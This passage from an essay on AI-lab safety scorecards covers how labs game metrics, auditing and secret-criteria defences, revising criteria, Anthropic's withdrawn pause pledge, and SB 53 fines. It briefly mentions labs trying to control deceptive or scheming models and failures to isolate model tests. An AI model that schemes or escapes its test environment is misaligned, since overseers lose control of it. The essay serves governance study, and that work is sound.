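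The lab's total effort stays the same, but its score more than doubles and safety falls by about a tenth. Readers of the scorecard would think the lab had made progress. The lab hasn't lied, and its visible work is useful, but it now puts too much of its effort into that work.

A scorecard may also lead a company to put more effort into safety overall. In this example, safety returns to its original level when total effort reaches 125 units, so the scorecard improves safety only if it raises total effort by more than a quarter.

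The functions are invented, and different ones would give different figures. The fall in safety is more general, because whatever the functions, a lab that already divides a fixed amount of effort in the best way for safety can't become safer by moving some of it.

However, a real lab may not start from the best division. If a secretive lab put 1 unit into visible work and 99 into hidden work, its safety would be 30.8, and a small reward that moved it to 10 and 90 would make it safer. A scorecard that makes a careful lab less safe can also improve a lab that cares nothing about safety. Without the scorecard, that lab would do no safety work. If the scorecard led it to spend 100 units, all of them would go into visible work, and its safety would rise from 0 to 10.

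The result also depends on the two kinds of work competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best reward for the measured task when the other task can't be measured. Leaving out a correction for risk, it is

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is how much unmeasured work he drops for each extra unit of measured work. In the lab example he drops one unit, because total effort is fixed. At 10 and 90, an extra unit of either kind of work adds about 0.16 to safety, so the best reward is zero.

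If doing one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the formula gives a larger reward. For example, a lab that has to publish an account of every incident must record incidents, and its engineers can use those records to find weak spots. A grader should therefore prefer to reward visible work that is hard to do without also improving the hidden work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to offer no reward even for something easy to measure. A homeowner could pay a builder a bonus for finishing on time, but the builder might then neglect details that she can't check. If those details matter enough, a fixed fee is better. This assumes that the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. The argument against scorecards likewise assumes that labs will do hidden safety work for their own reasons. That seems plausible for labs whose staff are frightened of what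 they are building, but less so for others.

### How rated firms and surgeons responded

Investors have used ratings of companies' environmental conduct since the 1990s, which provides some evidence of how companies react. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, found that firms improved after getting poor environmental ratings. They expected the strongest response from firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain.

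Good ratings seem to have the opposite effect. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) summarises a study of early ratings by KLD, a pioneer of ESG rating, which found that firms did worse after a favorable rating. A scorecard might therefore help most with the lowest-rated labs and do some harm with the highest-rated. That is another reason not to give a lab an A just because it is better than its rivals.

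The ratings also only partly predicted how firms behaved. KLD recorded environmental problems as "concerns" and good practices as "strengths". In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that firms with more concerns went on to pollute slightly more and break slightly more rules. Strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations. *Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010) found that firms with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to release more toxic chemicals and comply less with the law.

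The dirtiest firms may face the most pressure to write reports, so the correlation doesn't mean that writing reports causes pollution. Labs with the most worrying models may also face the most pressure to publish good policies, so grading labs on their policies could be misleading.

The best-known evidence of gaming comes from heart surgery. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on it, which gave surgeons a reason to avoid patients who were likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) studied Medicare patients at risk of needing such surgery. It found that the report cards led doctors and hospitals to select their patients, though they also improved the matching of patients with hospitals. It concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run, because overall they raised costs and worsened patients'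 health, especially among sicker patients.

If graders took points off for every breach during testing, a lab could improve its score by running fewer dangerous tests, just as a surgeon could improve his by turning away the sickest patients. The lab would then know less about its models, and its customers might discover problems that the skipped tests could have found.

Yet report cards also seem to have improved surgeons' work, and not only because surgeons feared losing patients. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found that surgeons in Pennsylvania responded four times as strongly to learning how well they were doing as they did to profit. This is encouraging for scorecards that show labs exactly where they fall short, if the people who run labs respond to such information as surgeons did.

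*Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a Healthcare Economist blog post on this research, concludes that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them, which is also when doctors select patients. Sending labs their scores privately might therefore prevent gaming but also lose the improvement. Kolstad's study doesn't show that private feedback would have been enough, because his surgeons knew that others could read their results too.

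### What is known about labs

Stelling and colleagues expect public assessment to influence companies through their reputations, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But reputation depends on what outsiders can see, so concern for it can also lead a company to make commitments for show. SaferAI's graders would have trouble spotting these, because they read only the frameworks.

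The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 finds that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial behaviour or positions on legislation. It concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is the panel's judgement, and nobody has measured how often the companies keep their promises. The finding also doesn't show that scorecards caused the gap, since companies have other reasons to make such statements, such as reassuring customers, investors and legislators.

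Well-documented cases of a lab changing a safety practice because of a scorecard are hard to find. The institute lists progress that companies have made, and some of it matches what graders ask for. For example, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework, and Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks. But the institute also notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The threat of a fine seems more likely than a low grade to have prompted these changes.

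Changes in rank are no better as evidence. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes may reflect whether each company responded to its previous grade, but they could also come from noise in the grades or from the two indicators the institute added.

The clearest thing labs do because of a scorecard is answer the Index's survey, which wouldn't exist without the scorecard. But answering a survey is a much smaller step than changing how a company trains or tests its models. A grader had more substantial influence on G42's framework, but SaferAI helped write it, so it shows the effect of advice rather than of a score.

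Graders could learn more from an experiment. SaferAI's current suggestions for improvement are public, so it would have to write new ones. It could publish these for a random half of its 65 criteria and hold the rest back for a year. If companies improved more on the published half, publication was probably the reason. The experiment would delay some useful advice by a year, and it would show only whether companies changed their frameworks, not whether they changed what they do.

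### Defences against gaming

Before publishing a criterion, a grader can ask how a lab would cheat, which Manheim (2023) calls pre-gaming in *Building less-flawed metrics*. A grader could pay someone to write the emptiest possible framework that would still score 90%. This would cost little and expose many weak criteria. However, Manheim warns that a designer who blocks every trick can end up dictating exactly how people must work. That is a serious drawback when nobody knows the best way to work.

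A grader can also give credit for costly demonstrations instead of statements. Suppose a good score on customer checks is worth $10 million to a lab. If a lab can earn that score by writing a paragraph about its checks, careful and careless labs will both do so, because writing one costs almost nothing. If the grader instead requires a test in which outsiders try to get past the checks, a lab with a working system will take it, because the test costs $4 million. A lab without one won't, because it would have to build the system first, bringing the total to $20 million.

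The demonstration works because it costs a careful lab less than it costs a careless one. If it cost every lab $9 million, it would show only that a lab had $9 million to spare. The demonstration also puts small labs at a disadvantage. If a good score were worth only $2 million to a small lab, the lab wouldn't pay for the demonstration even if its system worked. A published demonstration may also show attackers where a safeguard is weak.

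Unannounced sampling by auditors makes it harder for a lab to prepare for an inspection. If a lab breaks its own isolation rules in 5% of its test runs, an auditor who checks 20 runs at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one violation, and an auditor who checks 60 has a 95% chance. The lab can't tidy up only the runs the auditor will check, so it has to follow the rules in all of them.

Sampling requires access to the lab and to records that staff can't alter, and the auditor will see sensitive material. It also tends to miss rare failures. If a lab breaks the rules in one run out of 10,000, a check of 60 runs will almost certainly miss it. Sampling also works only for things a lab does often. A lab sets its threshold for biological risk once every year or two, which gives an auditor too few decisions to sample.

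Graders can withhold some of the criteria, as examiners do. Students who know the syllabus but not the questions have to study all of it. Suppose a grader announces five areas and then draws one at random to inspect closely. A lab that has prepared only one area has an 80% chance of being inspected on one it hasn't prepared. Manheim thinks secrecy can work if people understand the goal without knowing the measure. But secrecy is a problem when practices are unsettled, because a lab that doesn't know how to prevent scheming learns nothing from a grader who won't say what she is looking for.

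If a grader keeps its criteria secret, labs that want to improve can't use them as a guide, and the public can't check them. The grader could favor one company without anyone being able to tell. The criteria also tend not to stay secret, because labs can often work them out from the results. Manheim therefore suggests using a secret measure once and then replacing it.

The Index already has some of this protection because its reviewers choose their own weights, so a company can't calculate how many points a new document will earn. A company can make that calculation for SaferAI's ratings, since SaferAI publishes its checklists and weights. SaferAI's graders therefore depend more on the criteria being hard to satisfy with words alone, but many of the criteria can be satisfied that way.

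Using several proxies for one goal can help even if some of them are crude. In the lab example, suppose graders find a rough way to detect hidden work, and the lab values the extra points at 2√h. The right reward would be three times as large, to match the extra weight of hidden work, but the lab would still move from 50 and 50 to about 26 and 74. Its safety would rise from 28.3 to 30.9, recovering more than three quarters of the lost safety.

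Several proxies are little better than one if a lab can fake them all in the same way. Manheim's example is a school that adds subjects to its tests when the pupils are copying the answers. A framework, a system card and a survey response may all come from the same few people in a lab's policy department. A combination of a framework, an outsider's test and confidential interviews with engineers would be much harder to fake. But the grader has to pay for all this evidence and think about how a lab could game each part. With so many measures, a lab that wants to improve may also find it harder to see what matters most.

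A simpler defence is to reward visible work less. In the lab example, if the lab valued its score at 0.5√v instead of 2√v, safety would fall by only 0.3 points instead of 3.3. A grader could do something similar by marking a published policy pass or fail, with no extra credit for a longer one. But a weaker reward also does less to motivate a lab that doesn't care about safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the work that is easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A lab could make its policy staff responsible for its score and give its safety engineers a budget that doesn't depend on it. This would protect the engineers from being asked to write documents. But it works only if the lab's leaders don't cut that budget to pay for more policy staff, and outsiders would find that hard to check.

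### Whether to publish the criteria

The main argument for publishing the criteria is that honest labs need to know what to do. Even if a lab isolates its test environments only to get a better score, the environments are still isolated. Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes in the criteria and lets labs object, sometimes correctly, that a criterion is wrong. This matters a great deal when graders are unsure of the criteria.

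Publishing a criterion does the most harm when a lab can satisfy it without doing the safety work it is meant to measure. If a framework only has to mention open-ended red-teaming, a company can comply by adding a sentence. Hiding the criterion would make this harder, but requiring the testers' report would be better. Graders who keep criteria secret are often protecting weak ones that they could have improved.

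However, a grader who wants to know how a model behaves without coaching must keep her test questions private, or the lab may train the model on them. An auditor shouldn't announce which records she will read. Both can still publish the goal and the scoring rule beforehand and keep only the sample secret.

The auditor can publish the sample after the grading so that everyone can check her work. She has to write new questions for every round, and the public can check the grading only afterward. Still, this keeps most of the benefit of open criteria, since a lab can know that the auditor will check isolation without knowing which 60 runs she will pick.

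## Revising criteria without losing comparability

Audit rounds are hard to compare if the auditor writes new questions or adds new criteria each time. After the breaches of summer 2026, for example, a grader might sensibly start scoring how well labs isolate their test environments. If a lab's score then drops from 60% to 55%, the lab may have become less careful, or it may have been just as careless a year earlier, when the grader didn't score isolation.

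The grader could keep her scores comparable by leaving her list of criteria unchanged, but she would then be tracking progress on a list she knows is incomplete. Unlike a fridge inspector, who can use the same form for thirty years, someone who grades AI labs should expect to learn within a year or two that some of her criteria were wrong.

### How three scorecards have changed

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University, scores how openly companies describe their models. It isn't a safety scorecard, but its three editions show the problem clearly:

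| Edition | Companies | List of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised | 40 |

The index's average score rose by 21 points in 2024. Companies that appeared in both editions gained 19 points on average, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, so the other two points came from companies joining or leaving. Some of the 19 points may not reflect a change in conduct either. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* the developers submitted reports. A company could gain points by directing the researchers to a document they had missed.

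*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced new indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and scored four companies for the first time. Its abstract describes the 18-point fall in the average as a deterioration. In announcing the results, Stanford University (2025) asked readers to keep the new criteria in mind, but readers can't tell from that how many of the 18 points to discount. The newcomers alone could explain much of the fall. If they averaged 20, for example, the other nine companies must have averaged about 49, and roughly half of the fall would come from the change in companies.

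Some of the decline looks real. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, far more than the average. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Meta and OpenAI dropped from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to the top two places. A harder list alone would have lowered every company's score without reversing the order. Still, the new indicators may happen to cover areas where Meta is weak.

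The Future of Life Institute changed its indicators much less. Its July 2026 edition kept 35 from the previous one and added two, on serious incidents and military use, both in the domain for current harms. If reviewers weighted the indicators in that domain equally, the additions could move a company's overall score by at most about 0.16 grade points. xAI's fall from a D to an F was a drop of at least 0.35, which is too large for the new indicators to explain. But they could explain OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C, because OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02. Reviewers would only have had to mark OpenAI about half a letter lower on the two new indicators than on the domain's other seven.

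The standard can change even when the list stays the same. The Index's reviewers can change their minds between editions about what matters most. Some grades also depend on whether a company has its harms under control. A company that did nothing new on safety between the institute's evidence cut-off in November 2025 and the next one in June 2026 could deserve a lower grade if its models had become more dangerous.

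SaferAI made one large change to its method after its first ratings in 2024. It narrowed its evidence to safety frameworks, so the first ratings aren't comparable with later ones. Stelling and colleagues now keep the method fixed so that they can track each company as it updates its framework. As a result, the 65 criteria still don't cover the isolation of tests, and a lab that fixed weaknesses in its isolation wouldn't score higher on SaferAI's scale.

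### Linking old scores to new ones

A grader who has to change her list can score the evidence under both versions. Suppose a lab scored 60% last year on the old list and 45% this year on the new one. She fills in the other two scores:

| | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's evidence | 60% | 38% |
| This year's evidence | 66% | 45% |

The lab improved by six points on the old list and by seven on the new one. Its published score fell by 15 points only because the new list is harder.

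Of the two added scores, the 66% is fairly reliable, because this year's evidence usually covers everything on the old list. The 38% is more doubtful, because nobody asked the lab about the new items last year. If she scores the missing answers as zero, the lab will seem to have improved more than it did. She should therefore rely more on the old list where the two comparisons disagree. Double scoring also takes more work, though much less for a scorecard of nine companies than for one of hundreds.

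She can also split the scorecard into a core that stays the same for several years and a part that she revises freely. Exam boards do something similar when they repeat a few questions from one year to the next to find out whether a new paper is harder. She would use the core to measure the trend and the whole list to work out this year's grade. The core should consist of practices that are unlikely to go out of date, such as reporting incidents and keeping test environments off the internet.

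A fixed core of settled practices shows whether labs are doing what everybody already knows they should, but reveals little about whether they are getting closer to controlling a deceptive model. Labs also have years to learn how to score well on it, and once every lab gets full marks, it can't show further progress. A grader could set a rule in advance for retiring an item, for example when eight of nine companies have met it for two years.

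If a grader changes criteria whenever she likes, a company can suspect her of changing them to hurt it. To reduce this suspicion, she can give each criterion a review date, say two years away, when it lapses unless she publishes a reason to keep it. She should also announce changes before she collects the evidence, while she doesn't know which companies will gain from them.

Finally, a criterion can take effect only when a lab's models reach a stated level of capability. A grader could write today that a lab must protect its weights against foreign intelligence services once its models can do most of the work of AI research. The list wouldn't need to change when such a model arrived, and labs would have years of warning. Anthropic built its safety policy this way, and its experience was discouraging.

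### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Meeting that commitment could have required a pause. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer promises to hold back regardless of what competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this version the policy's most significant update yet.

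The first of three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave is that it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

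The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. The third is that a company may be unable to meet the later requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

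Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, in which case it will at least match them. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most likely situation and also the one in which a pause would hurt the company most. In April the company added a very weak commitment to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

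In exchange, Anthropic now gives outsiders more to read. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, the first of which came out in February. METR reviewed part of that report and objected, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that its argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. Nobody could have objected so specifically to the old pledge, but that pledge could in principle have stopped a release. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on what a Risk Report implies.

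### The charge of moving the goalposts

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar pledges. They call this a "moving goalpost" and argue that it has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. The institute points out that these proposals would require companies in several countries to stop together on verifiable terms. It adds that the proposals leave open what would trigger a pause and who would decide. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, so they may be especially quick to see a retreat.

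The charge of moving the goalposts is only partly right for Anthropic. Its new policy still lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, but the company has withdrawn its promise to do these things alone. That is more honest than lowering the standard and claiming to have met it, but it also means that, by Anthropic's own account, the company may go ahead without safeguards it considers necessary for the industry.

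People also disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic's employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, which is very different from keeping it only if other companies did the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

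The commenter seems right that the change was large. Even readers who found the escape clause in the 2025 policy would have expected Anthropic to stop in some situations where it now makes no promise to do so.

### Evidence that separates learning from retreat

Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish a change log that gives the reason for each revision. They contrast Anthropic, which explained version 3.0 of its framework at length, with xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened parts of theirs in 2025 without clear justification. xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It used to promise to notify law enforcement immediately, but now says only that it "may" do so. It also removed the thresholds in its draft soon after Grok 4 exceeded some of them. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to mention a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate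 of progress, and now refers only to "historical rates".

A log makes it possible to argue about a change, though a company that is retreating can write reasons too. Several changes can be compared on what the company said and what else was happening:

| Change | Stated reason | Ground for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests every six months instead of three | The shorter interval led to rushed tests | Anthropic had just missed the interval by three days |
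| Anthropic, May 2025: its ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Mass misuse is more likely to come from users who get past the safeguards than from theft | Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month |
| xAI, August 2025: no specific capability thresholds | No clear reason | Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no unconditional pledge to pause | Ambiguous tests, politics and competitors | Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold |
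| Anthropic, July 2026: the threshold for automated research requires overall AI progress to speed up | The threshold should capture the start of rapid self-improvement | Anthropic had already redefined it in April |

The October 2024 change looks most like learning because the reason for it concerns the quality of the tests, a three-day delay is trivial, and Anthropic (2026) lists the lapse on its own page of policy updates. The xAI change looks most like retreat, because a company that had learned its thresholds were badly chosen could have replaced them with better ones.

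The others are harder to judge. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Although the timing looks bad, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk the same day as that statement, even though it had concluded that the threshold didn't apply. Under the July change, AI could be doing a great deal to speed up research without crossing the threshold, as long as other obstacles kept overall progress steady. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains the change in its change log, where Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Graders who want a criterion to take effect at a capability level should expect the same difficulty, and would do better to tie it to an event that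 outsiders can see.

A grader can also check whether a stated reason for changing a standard concerns the risk itself. A finding that a safeguard doesn't work, or that a danger is smaller than people thought, is a reason to change the standard, but a competitor's lack of the safeguard is not, because a stolen model is just as dangerous whatever other companies do. A company may still have good reason to go ahead without the safeguard if stopping alone would make things worse, but a grader of underlying safety shouldn't give credit for that.

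When a company writes a commitment, it could also state what finding would lead it to loosen that commitment. This statement would be the best evidence for judging a later change. Anthropic, for example, could have written in 2023 that it would drop the pledge if tests were inconclusive and no government had acted by 2026. Critics could have objected then, and the revision would not have been a surprise.

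SaferAI's scores don't settle the dispute over the new policy. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2, because version 3.0 appeared after their assessment had closed. A score for version 3.0 might not be much different. If a commitment to pause had the average criterion weight of about 1.5%, a drop from 75% to zero on that criterion would lower the total by just over one percentage point. Anthropic could regain that point with its Risk Reports and external reviews. The score on the individual criterion would show what happened to the pledge more clearly than the total.

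### Fining companies that break their own frameworks

Under California's SB 53, a company that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It can still change the framework, but it must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. This gives the public roughly the change log that SaferAI wants.

The $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of sales for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, so a single fine wouldn't persuade it to delay an important model. The total could grow if each release or test counted as a separate violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as one. A public finding that a company had broken its word might hurt it more than the fine.

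Even a small fine for breaking a promise gives a company a reason to be vague. If it promises that attackers will get past its safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts, it might break that promise through bad luck or because somebody invents a better attack. A court would struggle to say what would break a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The vague promise costs the company nothing, and the company can still do exactly the same work.

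Companies show signs of such caution, though the law may not be the cause. The Future of Life Institute found that as legal deadlines approached, companies published fuller frameworks that sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds. But xAI published its vaguer framework in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, and companies had used words like "appropriate" long before anybody could fine them.

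A company can also keep its ambitious promises out of the document the law covers. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of that policy because they found it more comprehensive than the compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025. Anthropic may just want to keep legal detail out of its main policy. Still, a grader should check which document each promise is in and give more credit for those a regulator can enforce.

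Lawmakers can limit companies' incentive to promise less by requiring certain content, as the EU's Code of Practice does for companies that sign it. They could also require that weaker promises take effect only after a delay, say six months, and never apply to a model that has already been through its dangerous-capability tests. A company could still correct a bad threshold, but it couldn't remove one because its newest model had just crossed it. Without rules like these, SB 53 probably does more to hold companies to the clear promises they have already made than to get them to make new ones.
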